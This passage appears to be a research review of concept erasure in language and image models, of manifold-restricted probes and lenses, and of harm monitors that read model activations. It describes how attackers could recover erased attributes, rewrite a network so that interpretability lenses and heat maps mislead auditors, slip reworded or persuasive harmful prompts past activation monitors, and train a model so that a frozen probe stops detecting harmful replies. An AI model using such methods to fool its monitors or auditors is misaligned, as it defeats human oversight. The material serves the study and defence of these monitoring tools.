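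LEOPARD searches for the projection that minimizes this distance. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer erases more of the attribute but also more of everything else. Like LEACE and INLP, LEOPARD applies the same projection to every activation, wherever it lies on the manifold.

### Small steps along the manifold

Avitan and colleagues' own method, MANCE, edits each activation according to the natural activations around it. It rests on what they call the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis, that edits confined to the manifold do less damage to other attributes for the same effect on the target. Each round of MANCE has four steps:

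1. Estimate the tangent directions at the activation x by local principal component analysis of its natural neighbours.
2. Calculate the gradient of a nonlinear probe for the attribute, scale it to length 1, and keep only the part along the tangent directions.
3. Multiply each remaining component by its singular value, which measures how far the neighbours spread in that direction. Scale the result to length 1 and call it û.
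4. Replace x with x − λ(x · û)û, where λ is as large as a cap allows.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, of which the first two are tangent directions with singular values of 5 and 1, and the probe's gradient is (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). Projection leaves (0.48, 0.36, 0). Weighting gives (2.4, 0.36, 0), so û is about (0.99, 0.15, 0). The edit moves the activation mainly in the direction in which its neighbours vary most, and leaves the third coordinate unchanged even though the probe was most sensitive to it.

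The cap limits each move to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours, which Avitan and colleagues call the radius:

λ = min(64, 0.1 × radius / |x · û|)

If the radius is 10, the activation may move by at most 1. If its component along û is 4, then λ is 1/4, and the component falls from 4 to 3.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight, because removing the most obvious trace of an attribute can leave others that a new probe will find. The neighbours always come from the original activations, so the tangent estimate doesn't drift with the edits. The activation itself can still drift off the manifold, because 60 moves of a tenth of the radius could add up to six times the radius, and no step pulls it back. The tangent estimate is also poor where natural activations are sparse or the manifold bends sharply, and other ways of estimating tangent directions might do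 better.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. Neither of these steps respects the manifold, so MANCE++ is only partly constrained to it.

### Thirty-nine language settings

Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three attributes from each model's middle-layer activations: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a short biography, and the safety of the model's reply. This gives 39 settings. In each one, they also chose a control concept that the eraser should preserve. The control was profession for gender and helpfulness for safety.

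Leakage is a new probe's accuracy minus the share of examples with the more common answer. The table shows the results when accuracy on the control concept could fall by at most 3 percentage points. A setting is at chance if its leakage is within half a percentage point of zero. AmbCE++, the unconstrained version of MANCE++, uses the same preliminary steps and kind of probe but follows the full gradient.

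| Eraser | Average leakage (points) | Settings at chance | Settings within the damage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 | 39 |
| Unconstrained twin | 9.8 | 11 | 30 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 20 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 | 37 |

The averages cover only settings within the damage limit, so the twin's 9.8 points leave out the nine settings where it did too much damage at every step. (Another of the paper's tables puts Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser, within the limit in only 13 settings.)

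Results vary widely by attribute. Gender is hard to erase without damaging profession, because the two are correlated. In seven models, the twin left 15 to 30 points of leakage for gender, while MANCE++ left less than one. For sycophancy, the preliminary steps alone brought the probe almost to chance on average, so the manifold constraint could add little.

On the safety attribute, MANCE++ reached chance in 11 of the 13 models. With up to 5 points of damage allowed, the probe's average accuracy was 51.2 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent after LEACE. Always guessing the more common answer would score 51.0 per cent. But the twin also did well. In most models it left the probe at most 2 points above chance, within the 3-point limit. Its worst result, apparently in Gemma-2-2B, was 18.5 points above chance. The safety results therefore support the hypothesis much more weakly than the gender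 results do.

Few developers would want to erase the safety attribute, but an attacker who can edit activations might, because a probe for harm depends on it. If the hypothesis is right, constraining the edit to the manifold would help the attacker keep the model's replies useful.

Avitan and colleagues also erased 40 facial attributes from an image model's activations. When the control attributes were nearly unrelated to the target and could lose up to 5 points, the twin left 0.7 points of leakage and MANCE++ left 0.0. When they were strongly correlated with the target, the twin left 5.8 points and MANCE++ left 2.5. MANCE++'s advantage again seems greatest when the target and control attributes are correlated.

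### An unequal twin

Avitan and colleagues attribute the gap between MANCE++ and its twin to the manifold constraint, but the twin lacks both the projection and the cap. For every activation, it uses a multiplier of λ = 29.31, the average from the MANCE++ runs.

Two erasers can have the same average multiplier but different average movements. Suppose two activations both have a radius of 10, and their components along û are 4 and 0.02. MANCE uses multipliers of 0.25 and 50, so it moves each activation by 1. Those multipliers average about 25. If the twin multiplies both components by that average, it moves the first activation by about 100 and the second by about 0.5. An eraser that moves some activations 100 times too far will damage other attributes whether or not it stays on the manifold.

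Researchers could separate the two effects by running a version that follows the full gradient but keeps the cap. If it did as well as MANCE++, the benefit would come from the short steps and not from their direction.

Avitan and colleagues also chose which round to report in a way that makes the erasers look better. Each iterative eraser produces edited activations at every round, and they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the damage limit. They measured both leakage and damage on the same 2,400 test examples they used for the final result. Accuracy on that many examples has a standard error of about 1 point, so the best of 60 rounds will tend to look better than it would on new examples. This applies to the twin too, so it can't explain a gap of almost 10 points, but 0.0 is still an optimistic estimate of what an attacker could recover.

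### What a stronger adversary might recover

The probe that measured leakage was weaker than the one that guided the erasure. It had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, while the guiding probe had 512 units and trained for 800. An attacker could use a larger network, more data or a different type of classifier.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, show that a small probe can miss information that remains after erasure. They tested a simplified version of their eraser on gender. Small neural networks then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each example with stored ones, was right about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which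 showed that the information had been present and the networks had failed to learn it.

The same could be true of some of MANCE++'s results. Leakage of exactly 0.0 probably means the probe gave the same answer for every example, which can happen because the attribute is gone or because training failed. Akbari and colleagues guard against this by testing three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reporting the highest accuracy. Applying the same tests to MANCE++ and its twin would check the main result with little work.

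An eraser can also hide an attribute without destroying it. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that some earlier nonlinear erasers learn invertible functions, which someone could in principle undo. Their own projection can't be undone, because it maps many activations to the same point. MANCE moves activations by small amounts, and its tangent steps don't guarantee that activations with different values of the attribute end up at the same point.

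An attacker with the weights has easier options, such as skipping the erasure step or retraining the later layers to use whatever traces of the attribute remain. Avitan and colleagues tested what a probe can read from the edited activations, but not how a model behaves when it continues from them, so their results don't show whether the model would still act on the attribute.

With adversarial prompts, however, the constraint itself could be a weakness. In the three-coordinate example, MANCE never changes the third coordinate. This does little harm with natural text, because natural activations hardly vary in that direction. But a nonsense suffix might push activations along it, and MANCE would not undo this shift. If later layers responded to the shift as they do to the attribute, the attribute's effect would survive the erasure. An unconstrained eraser could change the third coordinate,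 but its probe also learns only from natural activations, so it might change that coordinate in the wrong way. Testing both erasers on the same adversarial prompts would show whether the constraint makes the attack easier.

### The cost of complete erasure

Akbari and colleagues argue that complete protection has a downside that earlier work missed because it looked only at final results. Earlier kernel methods convert activations into a large set of nonlinear features and apply a linear eraser to those features. This protects against a linear probe on the features, but an attacker can apply another nonlinear function to them, as the probe did when it squared the coordinate in the example with groups A and B.

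Their method, Obliviator, is designed to make activations statistically independent of the attribute, so that no function of the activation can predict the attribute better than chance. In each round, it trains a small network to make the activations less dependent on the attribute while preserving other information. It then selects the features that carry the most useful information and are uncorrelated with the attribute, and passes them to the next round. Obliviator has no manifold constraint. Its output can also have fewer coordinates than the original activation, and then a developer can't put it straight back into the model.

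In tests on BERT, Obliviator reduced an adversary's accuracy at predicting the erased concept to chance, while the best competing erasers left it 8 to 14 points above chance. The last part of the erasure was the slowest. In one setup for erasing gender from biographies, reducing the adversary's accuracy from 99 to 70 per cent took 22 seconds, while reducing it from 60 per cent to chance (about 54 per cent) took 324 seconds.

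How much the erasure damages other information depends heavily on how strongly that information correlates with the erased attribute. Akbari and colleagues erased the writer's dialect from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. They varied the share of happy tweets that were written in African-American English, and kept the share of sad tweets written in Standard American English equal to it. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent as the erasure progressed.

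| Share | Before erasure | Adversary at 75% | Adversary at 65% | Adversary at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, near-complete erasure caused a loss of less than 1 point. When they were most strongly correlated, the loss was almost 15 points, and most of it came after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent.

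Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose half of all tweets are happy, and that 80 per cent of tweets in one dialect and 20 per cent in the other are happy. A prediction that is independent of dialect has to label the same share of tweets happy in both. If that share is 50 per cent, at least 30 per cent of the labels in each dialect are wrong, and no other share gives a lower average error. Complete erasure would therefore reduce even a perfect classifier's accuracy to 70 per cent at best.

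The rest of the loss of accuracy depends on the model and the method. Obliviator removed gender completely from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession, when it used profession labels to guide the erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession.

This may also explain why Obliviator did worse in Avitan and colleagues' comparison, where the damage limit probably stopped it before it had finished. MANCE++ seems to avoid most of the damage, since it reduced gender prediction to chance while lowering profession prediction by an average of 1.4 points. It may be more precise, or a stronger adversary might show that its erasure was also incomplete.

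### Bounded regions in an image generator

Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, erased nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then attacked the model to test whether it would still produce nude images, which a probe can't show. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, their method cut nudity detections from 743 to 17.

BARRIER changes the model's weights rather than editing activations while the model runs. For each layer it retrains, it collects activations from images of the unwanted concept and finds their 64 main directions of variation. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles in each direction defines a box. Retraining can freely change the layer's response to activations inside this box. Two protected boxes extend from the first box's lower and upper ends to the most extreme activations in the sample, and BARRIER penalizes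 an upper bound on how much the layer's response can change inside them.

These regions use natural activations, but they aren't a manifold constraint like MANCE's, because they don't follow the manifold's shape and BARRIER doesn't require the new activations to stay near natural ones. With two directions, the unwanted concept's box is the central square of a three-by-three grid, and the protected boxes are just two opposite corners. With 64 directions, an activation falls in the lower protected box only if it is below the concept's range in all 64, which must be very rare. Miksa and colleagues describe the protected boxes as anchors for the penalty, not as a map of where other activations lie. The penalty also limits changes outside those boxes.

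The fit to natural data may not matter. In a test on small images, Miksa and colleagues replaced the widths estimated from the data with one uniform width. The model still forgot the target class about as well (97.7 per cent compared with 97.6) and produced the other classes equally well (99.4 per cent in both). BARRIER's attack results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of respecting the manifold.

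The table shows how often the model produced nudity without an attack and under three published attacks. UD and RAB use adversarial prompts, while CCE learns a new input vector for the erased concept. AdvUnlearn and STEREO were trained against adversarial attacks.

| Eraser | No attack | UD | RAB | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
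| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| UCE | 20.00% | 70.52% | 35.78% | 70.52% |
| MACE | 6.31% | 41.93% | 5.26% | 66.31% |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

Without an attack, BARRIER and ESD look equally good, but CCE succeeds 14 per cent of the time against BARRIER and 86 per cent against ESD. BARRIER's 4-point advantage over MACE under UD could easily be chance if there were only about 95 test prompts, which is consistent with most of the rates.

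STEREO resisted all three attacks better than BARRIER. It also did less damage to image quality, scoring 15.70 to BARRIER's 16.61 on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). The adversarial prompts almost never worked against AdvUnlearn, but CCE defeated it about two-thirds of the time. Training against attacks seems to work better than bounding the regions, but protection against one kind of attack doesn't always carry over to another.

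Miksa and colleagues attribute BARRIER's robustness to its constraints on activations. But their mathematical guarantees cover how well the model preserves other concepts, not how completely it loses the target. They also report no attacks on a version without the protected boxes, so the robustness could instead come from the retraining, which teaches the model to respond to the unwanted concept as if the prompt had asked for something else.

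## Probes and gradient readouts restricted to the manifold

The probes that measured erasure read the value of an activation, while other tools read gradients, which describe how the output would change if the input or activation moved slightly. Researchers can restrict either kind of reading to the manifold. An attacker has to move the activation to fool a probe, but can fool a gradient readout by changing the function around the natural activations while leaving every one of those activations unchanged.

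If natural data lie on the horizontal axis, y is always zero, so the functions f(x, y) = x and g(x, y) = x + cy agree on every natural input. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, c). With c = 50, judging importance by the gradient of g makes y seem to matter 50 times as much as x, although y doesn't affect the output on any natural input. Keeping only the part of each gradient tangent to the axis gives (1, 0) for both.

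### Heat maps that hide what a classifier uses

Image classifiers' decisions are often explained with a heat map showing the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold and almost any chosen heat map. This is possible because, for a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, agreement on the manifold fixes only d components of the gradient. If the heat maps are scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, the mean squared error between the new heat map and the chosen one is at most d/D. For handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and Pope and colleagues' upper estimate of 13 dimensions, that is about 0.017.

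Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1, so the discrimination shows up in the gradient. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 40 per cent of income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The new term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender seems irrelevant. Projecting the weights onto the tangent directions gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both classifiers, which makes the discrimination visible again.

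Anders and colleagues used the same trick on neural networks, retraining image classifiers so that their heat maps showed the number 42 whatever the picture. The heat maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. After tangent projection, the heat maps of the original and retrained networks looked much alike. When the researchers trained networks to manipulate the projected heat maps directly, they had considerably less success.

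That last experiment is close to the direct comparison missing for safety methods, since it tests one method with and without the constraint against an attacker who knows about the projection. But a heat map is not a safeguard, and the researchers didn't test whether the two kinds of heat map were equally informative. The protection also depends on estimating the tangent directions, which took 48 hours on four processors for CIFAR-10's small photographs.

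### The Jacobian lens

A language model turns its last activation into a score for every token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix U. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the same matrix to read an activation h from an earlier layer. It needs the Jacobian from that layer to the last one, averaged over many positions in ordinary text:

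scores = U × (average Jacobian) × h

The tokens with the highest scores suggest which concepts the activation makes the model more likely to express later.

The lens therefore combines a value, h, with a matrix of gradients. Mackey and colleagues split the Jacobian at each activation into a tangent part, which the network's behaviour on the manifold determines, and a normal part, which it doesn't. They prove that, for any chosen matrix B, some smooth function matches the network everywhere on the activation manifold but has an average Jacobian that differs from the network's by B. The only condition is that B sends to zero every vector that is tangent to the manifold at almost every point.

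The condition makes the manifold's shape matter. On the flat axis, (1, 0) is tangent everywhere, so B can't affect it. The lens multiplies the gradient by the activation (x, 0), so (1, 0) and (1, c) both give x. A flat manifold through the origin therefore protects the lens, but not a heat map.

On a circle of radius 1, no nonzero vector is tangent at every point. Adding 5y(x² + y² − 1) to a function leaves its values on the circle unchanged, because the term in parentheses is zero there. But it raises the average gradient over the circle by (0, 5), which raises the lens reading at (0, 1) by 5. Real activation manifolds also curve, so the lens is vulnerable to the same kind of change on them.

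The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but doesn't guarantee that a network can compute it. However, Mackey and colleagues also changed what the lens showed for a small language model while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. An attacker who can only write prompts can't do this. The risk is to auditors who use the lens to inspect a model that someone else trained or, as Mackey and colleagues warn, to inspect an AI system that can modify itself.

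### What the tangent-only lens loses

A lens built only from the tangent parts removes this exposure if the estimated tangent directions are right. Mackey and colleagues tested how much such a lens can still recover, using 371 prompts with a known correct readout, such as the intermediate fact in a two-step question or the correct spelling of a misspelt word. The table gives the median rank of the expected token, where 1 is best.

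| Model | Full lens | Tangent part only | Normal part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 24 | 84 | 46 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14 | 125 | 13 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 5 | 34 | 6 |

In OLMo and LLaMA, the normal part alone did about as well as the full lens, so most of the useful signal comes from the part that someone could rewrite. In an ordinary network, the same weights produce the behaviour on and off the manifold, and training favours some ways of extending it over others, so the normal part isn't arbitrary. But it need not stay informative in a network that someone has deliberately altered.

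Mackey and colleagues attribute much of the tangent lens's loss to cancellation. Each activation has its own tangent directions, and the lens averages over all of them. For example, if a function rises steadily around a circle, its tangent gradient points up on one side and down on the other, so the average is zero even though the gradient is equally strong everywhere.

They measured this with coherence, the squared size of the average matrix divided by the average squared size of the matrices. It is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they cancel completely. In layer 24 of Qwen, the tangent part was typically 46 per cent as large as the full Jacobian at a single activation but only 16 per cent as large after averaging, so its coherence was about an eighth of the full Jacobian's. In layer 12, its coherence was 88 per cent of the full Jacobian's.

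Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because in the late layers it was weakest in OLMo, the model on which the tangent lens did worst. Mackey and colleagues suspect that their tangent estimate is poor for OLMo. Two ways of estimating the tangent directions gave spaces that hardly overlapped.

They also tried using the exact Jacobian at each activation, which involves no averaging, so nothing can cancel. The tangent projection then reduced the share of expected tokens ranked first from 30 to 24 per cent in Qwen and changed it by less than half a point in the other two models. With the averaged lens, the share in LLaMA fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The local version still loses some signal, since the average of the median ranks worsened in all three models. But it might keep the protection and a good part of the signal, and it would be worth testing with attacks.

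This may also be why projection worked so well for Anders and colleagues. Mackey and colleagues point out that the earlier work mainly concerned input images, while coherence falls in a network's later layers. A heat map also uses only one gradient at one image, so signals can't cancel out in an average.

### Projecting the activation instead

Leaving the lens matrix alone and projecting only the activation often improved the readout. Averaged over six kinds of test, the median rank of the expected token went from 462 to 137 in Qwen, from 251 to 170 in OLMo and from 24 to 19 in LLaMA. Much of that gain came from one hard test, which covers unstated emotions and other abstract themes. In OLMo, the share of expected tokens ranked first fell slightly.

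Projecting the activation uses the tangent directions at one point, so it avoids the cancellation. The improvement also depends on how the model represents concepts. If a concept is a direction along which natural activations vary in strength, that direction is tangent to the manifold, so the projection keeps it and discards some of the noise. But if a concept lies on a circle around the origin, the activation points outwards, at right angles to the tangent, so the projection removes it.

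Tests with intermediate arithmetic results, which may involve curved structures, only partly fit this. The projection worsened the median rank from 7 to 26 in OLMo and from 7 to 17 in LLaMA, but improved it from 35 to 6 in Qwen.

None of these improvements makes the lens harder to manipulate. The averaged Jacobian still contains its normal part, so someone who rewrites that part can still change the readout of a projected activation.

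### Harm probes on reworded prompts

A probe that reads only activation values doesn't have this weakness. If natural activations stay the same, its scores do too, regardless of the gradients around them. It is instead vulnerable to prompts that move the activation to the wrong side of its boundary.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of reading harmfulness from activations in 15 chat models. This is a different group from the Mishra and colleagues who studied whether prompts can match steered activations. One method, Latent Guard, checks whether an activation points more towards the average harmful prompt or the average harmless one. Others were linear probes and small neural networks. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, the activation monitors were almost perfect, with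 an AUROC of at least 0.998.

The researchers then assembled 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. The 1,712 harmful ones included requests written in slang or dialect, wrapped in a persuasive justification, or styled after published jailbreaks. The 536 harmless ones had jailbreak-style wrapping or alarming words, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62. A linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class scored 0.81, about the same as classifiers that saw only the text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.75.

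A more practical comparison is with the model's own refusals. The typical model refused 32 per cent of the reworded harmful prompts and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones. When Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, Latent Guard flagged 23 per cent of the harmful prompts and the linear probe 31 per cent. A small neural network flagged 36 per cent, but it was clearly better than refusals in only two of the 15 models and clearly worse in two.

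### A monitor that copies the refusal decision

These monitors read the last token of the user's request. Latent Guard did better, catching 44 per cent, when it read the last token before the reply. But by then it is largely settled whether the model will refuse, and the monitor might only be detecting that refusal.

Mishra and colleagues tested this with prompts that one of two models refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated the probability that its monitor scores a prompt the model refused higher than one the model answered. They added the two probabilities and subtracted 1. Model A refused exactly the prompts that model B answered, so if both monitors gave the same scores, a probability of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and the result would be zero. If each monitor followed its own model's decisions, both probabilities could be 0.7, and the result would be 0.4.

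On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard's result was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On the reworded prompts, the later reading scored 0.42, close to the 0.49 for a direct estimate of whether the reply will begin with a refusal. All the readings that clearly caught more than the refusals did were strongly tied to the model's decision, so they can't provide an independent check on it.

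Some of the apparent gain also arose because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that didn't use the stock phrases. A more accurate count would make the models' own refusals look stronger and the monitors' advantage smaller.

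### Ordinary language as an on-manifold attack

Most of the rewordings are things a person might naturally write, so their activations probably lie near the activation manifold. Mishra and colleagues didn't measure the distance, and the jailbreak-style wrappers may be less natural than the slang or the persuasion. But if most of these prompts stay near the manifold, a check for unnatural activations would miss them. Restricting the probe to tangent directions wouldn't help either, because the restricted probe would give natural points the same scores as the original probe, as in the sheet-of-paper example, and so make the same mistakes.

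Persuasive framing is the clearest case. Models refused only about 5 per cent of harmful requests framed persuasively, compared with 65 per cent of those with surface changes such as slang. The activation monitors did somewhat better than refusals on persuasive requests, catching up to 26 per cent when they read activations at the end of the request, but they generally did worse on surface changes. For 568 of the 750 persuasive requests, Qwen3-8B answered and neither Latent Guard, at either position, nor a separate safety classifier flagged the request. A neighbourhood-based detector such as MTK might catch some of these, but only if the persuasion detectably changes the activations in some layer.

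Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial images are ordinary mistakes, which more training data should reduce. The probe results partly support this. With 2,000 examples per class, persuasive framing no longer lowered the linear probe's AUROC, and the probe ranked these prompts better than a text classifier trained on the same examples. Latent Guard's overall AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 with 20 times as much data, so the extra examples helped only a method flexible enough to use them.

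Training on more data can also shift a probe's mistakes to other kinds of prompts. Probes trained on many harmless but alarming requests were much better than the models at letting such requests through. But when the researchers set the threshold using only those requests, the linear probe flagged 59 per cent of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping. Nobody chose the rewordings to defeat a particular monitor, as an adaptive attacker would.

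### Training a model against its probes

Probe scores can also be used as a training signal, but the model itself may then learn to evade the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* addresses this risk.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction, both of which readily answer harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored the model's activations for harmfulness, and training adjusted the weights to lower the score. A second penalty kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to those it gave before training.

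When the probe was frozen during training, its harmfulness scores fell but the model kept giving harmful answers. Suppose harmful replies have an activation of 2, harmless ones have −2, and the probe's boundary is at 0. If training shifts everything down by 4, the probe classifies harmful replies as harmless because they are now at −2, but later layers can still distinguish them from harmless replies, which are now at −6. The researchers found a shift of this kind. Updating the probe after every step moves the boundary along with the activations, so a simple shift no longer evades the probe.

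They compared a single linear probe with 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activation. An activation counts as safe only if it passes all 16, and the safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 on 40 requests, where lower is safer. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. Usefulness is the average score, in per cent, on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

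| Model and training | No attack | GCG | Prefill | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 47 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 48 |
| Mistral, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 45 |
| Mistral, updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 45 |
| Llama without refusal, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 56 |
| Llama, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 55 |
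| Llama, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 54 |
| Llama, updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 56 |
| Original Llama with refusal | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 55 |

Updating the probes made a large difference with little loss of usefulness. The prefill results are the most impressive, because this attack succeeded against the original Llama more than half the time. The GCG results are weaker evidence, because GCG made even the untrained models' answers less harmful than a plain request did. The researchers acknowledge that neither attack was adaptive.

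At most 1 per cent of replies were explicit refusals, so the low scores don't show that the models learned to refuse. Many other replies changed the subject or only pretended to comply, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text. That could happen if harmful requests now lead to activations that the later layers handle badly, although the study didn't measure distance from the manifold. Neither kind of probe keeps activations near natural ones, because the safe region has no outer limit. Developers could add one, but training also changes the natural activations, so they would have to update the limit along with the probe.

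After training, new linear probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before. An automated tool that removes refusal directions raised the original Llama's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07.

Ordinary fine-tuning was far more damaging. Further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the polytope-trained Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.83, but the original Llama's only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training had made only a small change to a model that still lacked its original refusal training, and that almost any further training could override that change.
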